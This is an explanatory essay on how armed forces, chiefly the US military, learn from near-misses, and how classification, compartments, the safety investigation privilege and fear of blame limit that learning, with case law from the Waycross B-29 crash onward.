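# Learning from near-misses under military secrecy and classification

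## Why near-misses matter and what keeps them hidden in armed forces

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none, such as when two aircraft nearly collide or a technician drops a live weapon and it does not go off. Airlines, hospitals, power stations and armed forces all collect accounts of such events because near misses often have the same causes as accidents, and the people involved survive to describe them. Armed forces need these accounts more than most organizations because their young crews operate very dangerous machines and change jobs every few years. But armed forces also classify information, punish failure and mostly investigate themselves, so a warning can go for years without reaching anyone who could act on it.

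The US military calls an unplanned event that causes injury, death or damage a mishap. In 2025, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues at CNA, a research organization with long ties to the US Navy, studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense. They hoped near misses would help the department find precursors, the conditions that come before both harmless and harmful events. To learn how the services handle such reports, they talked to six specialists, who between them knew separate systems for bird strikes, naval cranes, parachuted cargo, Army safety data, Air Force safety data and airmen's own reports. So the records are spread across several systems even before any of them are classified.

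*Report Those Near Misses*, an October 2007 article in the US Air Force's *Flying Safety* magazine, describes a near-miss involving its author, an Air Force major named Edwards. He was leaving a forward operating base in a left turn while a C-17 transport came in to land. Each crew knew about the other, and the controller had given them different altitudes. The C-17 should have turned right, but it banked left and passed through Edwards's altitude too fast for anyone to take evasive action. Edwards flew on to Ramstein in Germany. Eight hours later, nobody wanted to fill in a form, because the problem had gone away by itself and a report might show that the crew who wrote it was at fault.

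Edwards urged crews to report anyway, citing a ratio that dates from Frank Bird's 1969 study of industrial accidents: for each serious injury there are about 10 lesser injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible harm. There is no reason to expect the same proportions among transport aircraft, but harmless events surely far outnumber harmful ones there too, so an air force that studies only its crashes misses most of the available evidence.

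The usual way to make it safe for crews to report near-misses is a just culture, a policy under which people can report honest errors without being punished, while recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing still bring discipline. Because the line between them is hard to draw, investigators often use a substitution test, which asks whether another person with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next error. A pilot who turned left after misreading a chart would probably pass the test, but one who turned left to show off would not.

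### The sailor who lost a tool

Much of the case for candid reporting comes from a group at Berkeley, chiefly Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, and from the organizational psychologist Karl Weick. In the 1980s they began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Their main example was the American aircraft carrier.

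Safety lecturers often retell one story from this literature. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can destroy a jet engine that sucks it in, so the ship sent its airborne planes to land bases while the crew searched. They found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck, even though admitting the mistake had stopped the whole ship's work. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm told the story in a 1995 article, and Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe brought it to a much larger audience.

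The anecdote concerns a single unnamed sailor, but fieldwork supports the rule behind it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on long stays aboard the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. They saw that the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had both the right and the duty to halt operations at once, without asking a superior, where they had expected orders and salutes. Superiors might later criticize the sailor's judgment, but they would not punish a wrong call, and they often praised a right one in public.

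Their explanation is that a carrier is too complicated for any one person, on board or ashore, to know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. Hardly any of the knowledge about how the tasks fit together is written down, and nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months. The only person who can see a particular danger may therefore be twenty years old and new to the ship. If that person keeps quiet, nobody else will know about the danger, however able the captain is. Weick drew the wider lesson that reliable organizations treat small lapses as symptoms and reward the people who report them.

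Besides relying on people to admit mistakes, the carriers had crew members cross-check each other's work. To catch a landing aircraft, crews must set four arresting-gear engines for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen in on the settings, and two separate stations repeated them aloud. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues also asked experienced deck officers and chiefs how many serious setting errors they knew of across the whole fleet, and they estimated six or seven in twenty years. This record is remarkable, but the fleet-wide estimate relies on memory, which is weaker evidence than a file of reports.

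A contributor to the US Navy maintenance magazine Mech described recalling the squadron's commander from a last flight before handing over command. A tool had been missing since the day before, but word came only once the aircraft was in the air. Work stopped while everyone searched, and a technician eventually found the tool at home in a trouser pocket. The system worked in that somebody spoke up and somebody senior put up with the embarrassment, but the report came a day late.

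The flight deck may not be representative of the rest of a navy. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original researchers studied parts of larger organizations, and those parts need not resemble the whole. Even on the carriers, people were candid about immediate physical danger but much less so about problems they had to report further up the hierarchy. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organization, very reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was already very serious. A sailor could immediately stop an aircraft from landing, but a captain had other considerations when deciding whether to tell an admiral that the training period had been too short.

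The habit of speaking up can also vanish quickly. In February 2001 the reliable crew of the submarine USS *Greeneville* became unreliable within hours, and the submarine surfaced under a Japanese fishing training vessel, the *Ehime Maru*, killing nine people on the ship. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, a sonar operator and another technician did not question what their commanding officer was doing, although their job descriptions required them to.

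Other scholars doubt that any amount of candour is enough. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents whatever their managers do. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is happening. Such accidents may be rare, but they come from the system's design more than from anyone's misconduct, and an added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. Robertson's review of Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* contrasts this normal accident theory with the belief that good organization can prevent serious accidents,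 for which the carriers are the standard evidence. Sagan's book tests both views against American nuclear history. For someone who collects near misses, the two views differ on how much each fix improves safety. If Perrow is right, acting on a report is still worthwhile, but it closes only one of many paths to disaster, so people have little reason to relax afterwards.

### Four barriers

People who complain about military secrecy tend to lump together four obstacles that differ in whom they keep from knowing and why.

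Classification is the legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance, because its release could harm national security. It shuts out the public, bereaved families, most academic researchers and civil safety regulators, and many employees of the firms that make the equipment. This secrecy has a serious purpose, because a good near-miss report explains how a weapon or sensor fails. An enemy who learns that a radar misreads a certain manoeuvre can exploit that weakness. The American classification rules that President Obama reissued in 2009 barred officials from classifying anything in order to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but the officials who decide what to classify often belong to the organization that made the error.

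A compartment further restricts classified information, keeping it from people who hold a clearance but are judged not to need it. The people it shuts out are colleagues, such as an engineer on a neighbouring programme, the safety officer of another squadron, and sometimes the designer of the part that failed. Compartments limit how much a single spy or careless officer can give away. The "need to know" test works for ordinary secrets, since a planner can usually say who needs the plan. It works badly for near misses, because much of their value depends on their being recognized by someone the report's first owner had not thought of. If two secret aircraft use the same fuel valve and it sticks on one, there may be nobody in that aircraft's programme who knows the other has it.

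The safety privilege is the US legal rule that keeps witness statements and analysis from a military safety investigation out of courts, discipline and public release. It withholds this material from prosecutors, commanders seeking to punish someone, lawyers pursuing claims, reporters and the families of the dead, even when it contains no national secrets. The privilege is meant to encourage witnesses to tell the truth, and investigators promise to keep their statements confidential and use them only to prevent further mishaps. It is supposed to help warnings reach other professionals, whom a compartment would shut out, but it excludes everyone outside the safety system. Edwards told airmen that a safety report gave them guaranteed immunity, though the legal protection is narrower than that.

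Fear of blame can hide a near-miss even when no rule requires secrecy. Nobody writes the report, so the warning doesn't reach even the unit's own safety officer. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, an early version of the article with the lost tool, thought organizations normally suppress failures and punish those who bring bad news. One of their examples is the American war in Vietnam, where officials rewarded cheerful reports with little regard for the truth and did not promote defeatists. They proposed to "institutionalize disappointment" by giving independent experts the standing job of looking for ways a plan could fail, so that finding a flaw is somebody's duty and not an act of disloyalty.

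Rank adds to the fear. A carrier captain told Rochlin and colleagues that a hundred things beyond a captain's control could "go wrong and wreck my career", which gives captains a strong reason to keep quiet about near-misses. Defense.info's *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (2026) uses the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* to argue that loyalty to a commander in the sea services does not require silence. Engineers had seen on video that debris struck the shuttle at launch, and some dissented from the official view while it was still in orbit. The fear itself serves no legitimate purpose, but the discipline that causes it does, because soldiers and civilians have a right to protection from reckless people in charge of weapons, and victims have a right to an answer.

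Fear and classification also need different remedies. A promise of confidentiality may persuade a frightened crew to report a near-miss, but it does not allow the report to be shared with another compartment. Declassification allows wider sharing, but only of reports that crews were willing to write. Officials who want to avoid embarrassment can also easily cite classification as their reason for secrecy, because it sounds more respectable.

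### What pooling is worth

These barriers can keep people from noticing a recurring hazard. Suppose that a hazard shows itself on average once in 1,000 missions, and ten units fly 1,000 missions each. On average, each unit will see it once, and the ten units together will see it ten times. Nobody sees a pattern in a single odd event, but an analyst who has two reports of it will notice one.

If events strike independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of any particular number of them. With an average of m reports, the chance of exactly k reports is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. To get the chance of at least two, subtract the chances of none and of one:

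P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

A single unit can expect one report, so m = 1 and the chance of noticing is 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26. If all ten units send their reports to one analyst, m = 10 and the chance is 0.9995. If crews report only one event in ten, the pooled chance falls to about 0.26 and the single unit's to about 0.005.

| Units whose reports reach one analyst | Chance of noticing if crews report every event | Chance if crews report one event in ten |
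|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.26 |

The average m is the hazard's rate, times the number of missions the analyst can see, times the share of events that crews report. Secrecy reduces the missions and fear reduces the reports. Cutting either to a tenth cuts m to a tenth, and cutting both cuts it to a hundredth. An armed force can still get most of the benefit without opening every file to everyone. With full reporting, an analyst who sees only three of the ten units has a chance of 0.80.

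If crews report every event but units share nothing, two or three of the ten units will on average spot the pattern themselves, and the other seven or eight will keep flying without knowing about it. If a crew from one of those units then dies in an accident, it will be true that "the service knew", even though the crew did not. If crews report only one event in ten and units share nothing, the chance that even one of the ten units notices the pattern is below 5%.

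The example depends on assumptions that may fail. It gives every unit the same hazard, but if the cause is a bad batch of parts that went to one squadron, that squadron will see all the events, and pooling reports adds little to what it can learn alone. If the part is wearing out, the rate rises with time and last year's reports understate the danger. Crews are most likely to leave out the events that make them look worst, which may be the ones that matter most. Somebody also has to recognize that two reports describe the same problem, which is far from certain when one unit logs a "control anomaly" and another a "hard landing".

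Pooling reports also lets the analyst set a stricter threshold for acting on them. In a file covering 10,000 missions, many trivial oddities will turn up twice by chance. Any quirk that produces one report on average has a 0.26 chance of producing two or more, so an analyst who chased every pair would soon lose the crews' trust. If the analyst waits for five reports, the chance of a false alarm over any one such quirk drops to about 0.004. The pooled file still gives a 0.97 chance of catching the real hazard at that threshold, while a lone unit would almost never catch anything.

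### Why a report is not yet a lesson

The analyst in the example recognizes the danger in a near miss, but experiments suggest that people often find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterward.

In their first study, students, NASA employees and contractors judged a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Pressed for time, the manager had cut corners, for instance by not looking into a possible design flaw. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused trouble after launch, but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. In the third there was no such luck, and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful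 one, and both well above the manager who had lost the spacecraft.

A second set of studies tested what people do after a near-miss. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on with a severe storm almost certain. They knew such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

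Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the drivers had lowered their estimate of the risk, and concluded that they had not necessarily done so; the same odds felt less frightening. A lower estimate would have had some basis, because at a 40% risk per passage a rover would survive three passages only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The participants were students and space contractors with a simulated rover, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a squadron in a war. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, since flying home safely reassures a crew much more than a sentence in an experimenter's briefing would.

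The wording of a warning has a limited effect on how people respond to a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios such as a hurricane approaching their home and an oil well in deep water. Those who understood an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk. Those who understood it as a disaster that almost happened did not show this effect. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for occupational-health specialists, interprets the same research as showing that people who hear that only luck prevented an accident take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. On that reading, a well-worded warning removes false comfort but does not make people more cautious than they would have been without the near miss. Tinsley wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic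 Scientists* in 2023 that bad leaders are sometimes to blame when organizations ignore near misses, but that more basic psychology also plays a part.

Holding managers accountable for near misses can discourage the reporting that a just culture depends on. Dillon and Tinsley regarded the failure to hold them accountable as a lost chance to learn, but if a near miss counts against a manager, that manager has a motive to prevent a report. A service can reduce this conflict by judging the decision and protecting the disclosure, so that a manager faces consequences for skipping an inspection but no further ones for admitting it. This separation is difficult in practice because the officer who judges the decision has usually learned of it from the disclosure.

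Some hazards will never produce two reports, however well a service pools them. A new missile may have a dozen test firings, and a nuclear alert may happen once in a career. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two ways organizations can learn more from so little experience. One is to examine a single event in more detail by collecting accounts from many people who saw different parts of it and interpreted it differently. The other is to study what almost happened, or might have, as if it had. Neither method settles what an event means. March and colleagues observed that when a pilot avoids a collision, the episode is evidence both that the danger is real and that the defences work, and nothing in the episode determines which of the two an organization should learn.

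In Edwards's case, much would depend on what the C-17's crew had heard, what the controller had meant, and how many feet separated the aircraft when they crossed. A short summary saying that two transports passed safely would be accurate but nearly useless. Secrecy tends to produce such summaries because security officers are most likely to strike out positions, sensor readings and exactly how a system failed. Those details could also show a reader whether skill or luck had kept the aircraft apart.

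## Privileged safety investigations in the US military

On 6 October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. The bomber was testing secret electronic equipment and carried a crew of nine and four civilian observers. Six of the crew and three of the civilians died. The Air Force's report on the crash led to the Supreme Court's main ruling on military secrets, though none of the judges in the case had read the report.

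### The report the widows could not see

The widows of the three civilians sued the government for negligence and asked for the accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force first refused, arguing that its own regulations kept such papers confidential. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the aircraft and everyone aboard had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. Instead, the Air Force offered to let the widows question the three survivors, who could reread their own statements first but could not testify about anything classified.

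The judge ordered the Air Force to show him the report so he could decide whether it held secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld his decision, but the Supreme Court reversed it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), holding that the government may withhold evidence when there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The head of the department must formally claim this state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then rules on the claim, but should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show the danger. The justices thought the circumstances showed it in this case because the aircraft had carried secret equipment, and they noted that the widows could still question the survivors. The widows settled for 75% of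 the original award, a loss that Inside the Air Force (2003) put at $50,000.

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, one of the engineers, died in the crash. In February 2000 she found a website selling old Air Force accident reports, which the service had opened to the public in 1996, and bought the Waycross file for $63 to learn what he had been working on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, the file contained almost nothing about that except a reference to removing secret equipment from the crash site. It did contain a list of mistakes. Maintenance supervisors had not complied with technical orders, nobody had fitted the heat shields meant to reduce the fire hazard in the B-29's engines, and the pilot had shut down the wrong engine. An online encyclopedia entry, *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, quotes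 the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft was "not considered safe for flight" because of the neglected orders.

Somebody in the Air Force had therefore recognized the danger before the crash and written instructions for removing it. The civilian engineer who survived later told Loether that quite a few B-29s had the same problem around that time. The warning reached the maintenance supervisors, who did not act on it. Secrecy kept the widows and the courts from learning of that failure, though it did not cause it.

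In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it declined. They then sued in the lower courts for the rest of the original award, arguing that Air Force officials had deceived the judges. The Third Circuit ruled against them on appeal in *Herring v. United States* (2005). It required proof that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court itself, and that the fraud had deceived the court. Because the families were accusing two officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements had no truthful reading. The judges concluded that the statements could be read truthfully, as claims that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked as well as what it was carrying. In 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

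That ruling did not settle whether the report held a real secret. In a footnote, the judges listed details that might have mattered in 1948, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the project's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. They thought it nearly impossible to say fifty years later what would have interested a Soviet spy. That is fair about those details, but it hardly explains why the widows could not have the pages about heat shields. If a judge had read the file in 1950, he could have separated those pages from the details that might have been sensitive.

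Government lawyers have used the privilege more often over time. The Los Angeles Times counted five formal claims between 1953 and 1970, and fifty between 1970 and 1994. One concerned the frigate *Stark*, where Iraqi missiles killed 37 crew members. Their families sued the contractors responsible for the ship's missile defences, and the government successfully claimed that the evidence was secret.

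### A separate privilege for candour

Most crash investigations contain no military secrets, and the armed forces protect them on different legal grounds. That protection began with the crash of another bomber, a B-25, on 17 May 1956. Soon after it took off from Lowry Air Force Base in Denver, a pilot reported that a propeller was turning too fast, and the aircraft crashed while trying to return. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the company that had made the propeller assemblies. An official let him look briefly at the Air Force's report, without copying it or taking notes, but the Air Force would not hand it over.

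The Air Force argued that it needed confidentiality to get candid evidence, not that the report held secrets. Its Inspector General explained that safety investigators could not compel testimony and so relied on promises of confidentiality, without which many witnesses would not be fully truthful. The manufacturers' experts who helped with investigations could also hardly be expected to fault their own company if a plaintiff could use their report against it.

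In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this reasoning and created the safety privilege. The privilege covered what private parties had told the investigators, any conclusions that rested on their testimony, and the Air Force's deliberations about policy. The court did not extend it to the mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit them from reporting on a broken propeller. The Air Force offered Machin the mechanics' reports with their opinions removed, but the court held that a mechanic's opinion that the propeller was defective was not privileged either, and that a judge should read the reports and decide which parts were. The Supreme Court had not required such a review in *Reynolds*, but the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the justices had been protecting military secrets there,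 whereas a judge who read about Machin's propeller could do no substantial harm.

The state secrets privilege and the safety privilege differ in purpose and strength. The state secrets privilege keeps information from an enemy, so it doesn't matter whether the witness spoke freely or under orders. The safety privilege protects candour, so it can cover a mechanic's admission of fatigue, even though that would be of no use to an enemy. A crash report may contain both kinds of material, and each kind needs its own justification. The Air Force's lawyer conflated the two justifications in the *Reynolds* affidavit by citing "flying safety" alongside national security.

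The safety privilege reached the Supreme Court after an accident on 9 October 1973, when the engine of an F-106B failed and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. Hoover sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. Since *Feres v. United States* in 1950, service members have been unable to sue the government for injuries arising from their service, so these cases tend to involve manufacturers. Two of the companies, Weber and Mills, wanted the unsworn statements that Hoover and the airman who had rigged the parachute had given to the safety investigators. Under *Machin*, they could not get the statements through the lawsuit, so they requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies.

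The fifth exemption, the one at issue, covers internal memorandums and letters that a private party could not legally obtain in litigation with the agency. An appeals court thought it included only the privileges that Congress had mentioned while drafting the law, which did not include the *Machin* privilege. In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the wording covered whatever a litigant could not normally get, and that it would be odd if someone who had been refused a document in court could obtain it by writing to the agency as a member of the public.

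The decision was narrower than the armed forces sometimes suggest. The companies had not contested that *Machin* protected such statements in a lawsuit, so the justices assumed that it did and said they were not deciding the point. Slides from a Marine Corps training course, *Protection of Safety Information*, nevertheless state that the case made the privilege apply across the United States. In practice this is nearly true, but the Supreme Court has never ruled that the argument about candour is correct.

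### What happens after a crash today

The current rules are in Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, still listed the instruction in May 2026. Each service adds its own regulations, but the main steps are the same.

Suppose an Air Force fighter crashes on a training flight, and a crew chief, who looked after the aircraft on the ground, suspects a panel was left unfastened. The Air Force first appoints a safety board, whose only purpose is to prevent another mishap. Its members should, wherever possible, have no stake in the outcome. They examine the wreckage, the flight recorder and the maintenance records, and interview witnesses.

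A safety investigator can promise confidentiality to a witness who hesitates to speak, such as a crew chief, but only if that witness would not otherwise cooperate. The investigator must make the promise explicitly and record it, and the board may not routinely promise confidentiality to everybody. Such promises are available in investigations of aviation and friendly-fire mishaps, and of mishaps involving complex systems or equipment and activities specific to the military. For any other mishap, the civilian head of the service has to approve them.

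If the crew chief then admits forgetting the panel, nobody may use the admission, or information derived from it, to discipline the crew chief, to decide whether an injury happened in the line of duty, or to settle a claim for damages. But the "guaranteed immunity" that Edwards promised airmen in *Flying Safety* covers only what the crew chief told the safety investigator. Investigators must warn witnesses that the privilege will not cover the same statement made to anyone else. The unfastened latch in the wreckage is ordinary evidence, and a commander can use it to punish the crew chief.

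A criminal trial can further weaken the promise of confidentiality. If an accused person needs a confidential statement for a fair defence, the judge may read it in private and order the disclosure of part of it. The service's civilian head can then consult the department's lawyers and consider releasing it for limited use.

Alongside the safety board, the service normally runs an accountability investigation, which gathers evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and the public. The department calls it a legal investigation in its instruction, and the Air Force calls it an accident investigation. Nobody who served on the safety board for the same crash or who holds a full-time safety job may join it. *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2015) sets out the Air Force's version, which also implements two federal statutes. One requires that, after a serious crash, most voting members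 of the accident board come from outside the unit involved. The other prevents parties to a lawsuit from using the board's opinion about the cause as evidence.

The accountability investigators get the physical evidence, the safety board's factual material and the names of its witnesses. They do not get the confidential statements or the safety board's analysis, so they have to interview the crew chief again. In the Air Force, this second interview is under oath. Safety investigators have much freer access, and the Marine Corps course teaches them that they may see everything in a legal investigation.

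The safety board's findings, recommendations, notes and staged photographs are privileged, as are the comments senior officers add when they review its report. The table lists who outside the service's safety system can receive this material.

| Recipient | Safety board's findings and analysis | Statements made under a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability investigators | No | No |
| Contractors | For a stated safety purpose, under a nondisclosure agreement | Only if working directly for the safety investigation |
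| Allied forces and other federal agencies | Under a reciprocal agreement | No |
| Families and the public | After a safety centre has removed identifying details, or at the service's discretion after 30 years | No |

Congress has very limited access to privileged safety reports. The chairman and the senior minority member of each armed services committee can ask in person for a briefing and read the relevant parts of a report at that briefing. They may not keep a copy or share the contents with their staff or other members.

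Families are told that the investigations have begun and that reports exist or are coming. They can read the accountability report and the factual part of the safety report. A dead pilot's father challenged this arrangement in the Eighth Circuit case *Brockway v. Department of the Air Force* (1975). The Air Force had given him the whole accountability report, some of the safety report, and the names and addresses of the witnesses, but withheld the witnesses' confidential statements, the board's conclusions and a report by Cessna. The court let the Air Force withhold the witness statements.

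A safety centre can make an analysis public by removing names, dates, places and anything else that would identify the crash or a confidential witness. The instruction forbids release if press coverage has made the sequence of events recognizable whatever the centre deletes, so the public is least likely to see the safety board's reasoning on the most widely reported crashes.

All these protections apply after a mishap. The instruction requires the services to investigate every mishap in the three most serious classes, and work-related mishaps in a fourth, but lets each service decide how to collect and analyse events below those thresholds, including near misses. The Marine Corps slides list hazard reports, which warn of a danger before it hurts anyone, among the documents that the public may be able to obtain, with personal details protected. According to the slides, only the senior member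 of a formal safety board may promise confidentiality, and investigators at unit level may not. A Marine who volunteers a warning before an accident can therefore have less legal protection than one whom a board questions afterwards.

### Suspected crimes and nondisclosure agreements

The separation between the two investigations is hardest to maintain when a mishap looks like a crime. If safety investigators find criminal conduct that helped cause the mishap, the instruction requires them to suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify military detectives. The officer who appointed the board then decides whether the board may continue.

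Under the procedure taught in the Marine Corps course, the safety board gives its factual evidence to the legal investigators, but it sends its privileged material to the Naval Safety Center and does not share confidential statements with the detectives. If a unit's own safety officer has been investigating, that officer is to tell the Safety Center that the event is "Not a mishap". This procedure honors the promise of confidentiality to witnesses, but it can also end the search for other causes. For example, a driver may have committed a crime by driving drunk in a vehicle whose bad brakes would also endanger the next driver.

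The Corps evidently worried about this, because the course listed stalled safety investigations among the Corps's current problems. The investigations had stalled when people misunderstood the rules, and according to the course, the delays severely degraded root-cause analysis and limited corrective action. The course also reported that people outside the safety system were getting access to privileged reports, which would give witnesses reason to doubt the promise.

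The Air Force has had trouble getting the findings to the people who could use them. Pilots and other aircrew had long received confidential briefings on mishaps after signing nondisclosure agreements, but the maintainers who service and repair the aircraft had not regularly received them. In August 2024, after a rise in maintenance-related mishaps, the service's chief of safety, Major General Sean Choquette, pushed to include maintainers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*, they would take annual training and then sign a nondisclosure agreement, after which they could read the full account of a mishap, including its causes and the board's recommendations. Signing is voluntary, but anyone who refuses cannot see the privileged material.

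A spokesperson said that the plan would bring maintainers "into the same trusted fold" as aircrew. The moderator of a popular unofficial Facebook page for airmen, which often publishes the first photographs of a damaged aircraft, suspected that the Air Force was also tired of accidents getting out and of Congress and the press demanding answers. The Air Force did not immediately respond when the magazine asked whether it also hoped to reduce the number of such photographs. One crew chief, speaking anonymously, welcomed the plan because major mishaps usually happen when missteps add up, and maintainers would finally see all of them.

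The crew chief has the stronger argument on safety. A maintainer who signs the agreement learns more than before, and photographing a wreck is different from reading a privileged report. Still, it is remarkable that the Air Force's spokesperson was describing the lack of regular training for maintainers as a gap in 2024, given that the B-29 at Waycross had crashed after maintenance supervisors neglected instructions about its engines. The agreement also excludes anyone who distrusts it, even though that person may still be servicing aircraft. The service could reach everyone by circulating versions without identifying details, which the instruction treats as no longer privileged. That would take more editing and remove some of the details that make a report useful, but nobody would need to sign anything.

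### Does confidentiality produce candour?

The system depends on the claim that witnesses tell safety investigators things they would otherwise withhold. The government set out its evidence for this most fully in the Justice Department's brief, *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1983), which cites Air Force figures. The service lost 665 aircraft and 781 people in aircraft mishaps in 1950, and 83 aircraft and 77 people in 1979. The Air Force credited this improvement of almost 90% to its flight safety programme, and called the safety reports a very important part of it.

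These figures are weak evidence that the privilege improved safety. They are totals, not rates, so they don't account for how much the Air Force flew each year. Jet engines, ejection seats, training and air traffic control also changed enormously over those three decades. Airlines became much safer in the same period, even though civil investigators could make witness statements public.

The government had a better argument, based on the Air Force's practice of interviewing the same witnesses twice. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, presented it to the Court in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984), according to the transcript of the argument. He said that in hundreds of cases, safety investigators had compared what a witness told them in confidence with what the same witness told the accident board. The confidential version, he said,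 frequently contained valuable information that the other lacked. Alito likened the accident board to a control group and thought the comparison showed the effect of confidentiality "with almost scientific precision".

Several justices were doubtful. Justice Rehnquist found it odd that people would say less under oath than in an informal interview, and Alito replied that people naturally protect themselves when someone may use their words against them. Chief Justice Burger wondered whether the safety board simply asked better questions. Alito thought this unlikely, since experienced officers sat on both boards and had the same technical help. Justice Stevens suggested that if only the accident board investigated, it might explore subjects it now left to the safety board.

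The comparison would be more persuasive if Alito had said how many pairs of statements investigators had examined, how often they differed and how often the differences bore on the cause of the accident. It also has a flaw that nobody raised at the hearing. A witness before the accident board risks both punishment and publicity, and the safety board removes both risks, so the comparison cannot show which of them had been keeping the witness quiet. If witnesses fear punishment rather than publicity, a service could publish far more of its findings and lose little candour, provided it kept its word about discipline. If they dread a dead colleague's family reading what they said, publishing that much would make them much less candid. A service could test this by offering some witnesses protection from discipline and a published report without names, offering others the present promise, and comparing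 how much each group disclosed.

The Justice Department argued in 1983 that it did not have to prove a sound empirical basis for the privilege, because the case depended only on the wording of an exemption. Otherwise it relied on sworn statements from Air Force leaders and on common sense. Common sense does offer some support. The brief quoted another appeals court's example of a crew chief who believes that a pilot was unwell before a fatal flight but is not sure enough to swear to it. Investigators want to hear that kind of suspicion, but a sensible person would keep it out of sworn testimony. The difficulty is greatest with manufacturers' representatives and other civilians, whom a safety board cannot compel to talk. A board can order airmen to testify, but an order is unlikely to make them share a hunch.

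Hoover's opponents pointed out that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil crashes, did not keep witness statements confidential. The government replied that the board could compel testimony, and that civil aviation had its own confidential scheme, run by NASA, for reports made outside an accident investigation. Israel protects its military debriefings by law. These arrangements suggest that some confidentiality is useful, but they differ too much to show how much the American services need.

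Critics have a stronger case when they object to how much else the privilege covers. The government told the Supreme Court that secrecy deprived the public of nothing, because witnesses would never have spoken without a promise of it. That may be true of a crew chief's admission, but a board could conclude from budget papers that headquarters had cut the training budget, and a general could comment on that conclusion, without any promise to a witness. Both the conclusion and the comments are privileged today. The services answer that investigators and reviewing officers also write more frankly when they know that outsiders will not read their work. This extends the argument for candour from frightened junior witnesses to senior officers, who have more power to resist an unwelcome finding and more reason to want it kept private.

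The Marine Corps course inadvertently strengthens the critics' case. It teaches that safety investigations solve systemic problems, while legal investigations look for individual fault and offer only a "Bandaid fix". If that is right, the public and the families get the findings about individuals but not the inquiry into whether the organization was at fault.

The contrast does not hold in every case, because a public inquiry can also find fault with an organization. In 2023 a contractor died after walking into the turning propeller of an MQ-9 drone during ground tests. In the findings that the Air Force made public, investigators cited her own mistake, but they also found that she had not been properly trained to approach a running aircraft and had received conflicting guidance about which areas around the drone to avoid. Nobody outside the system can check how often the safety board found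 more than the public inquiry, because that would require reading both reports on the same crash. The services may release the safety board's findings after thirty years, when most of the commanders concerned will have retired.

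## Nuclear weapons accidents and the engineers who were not told

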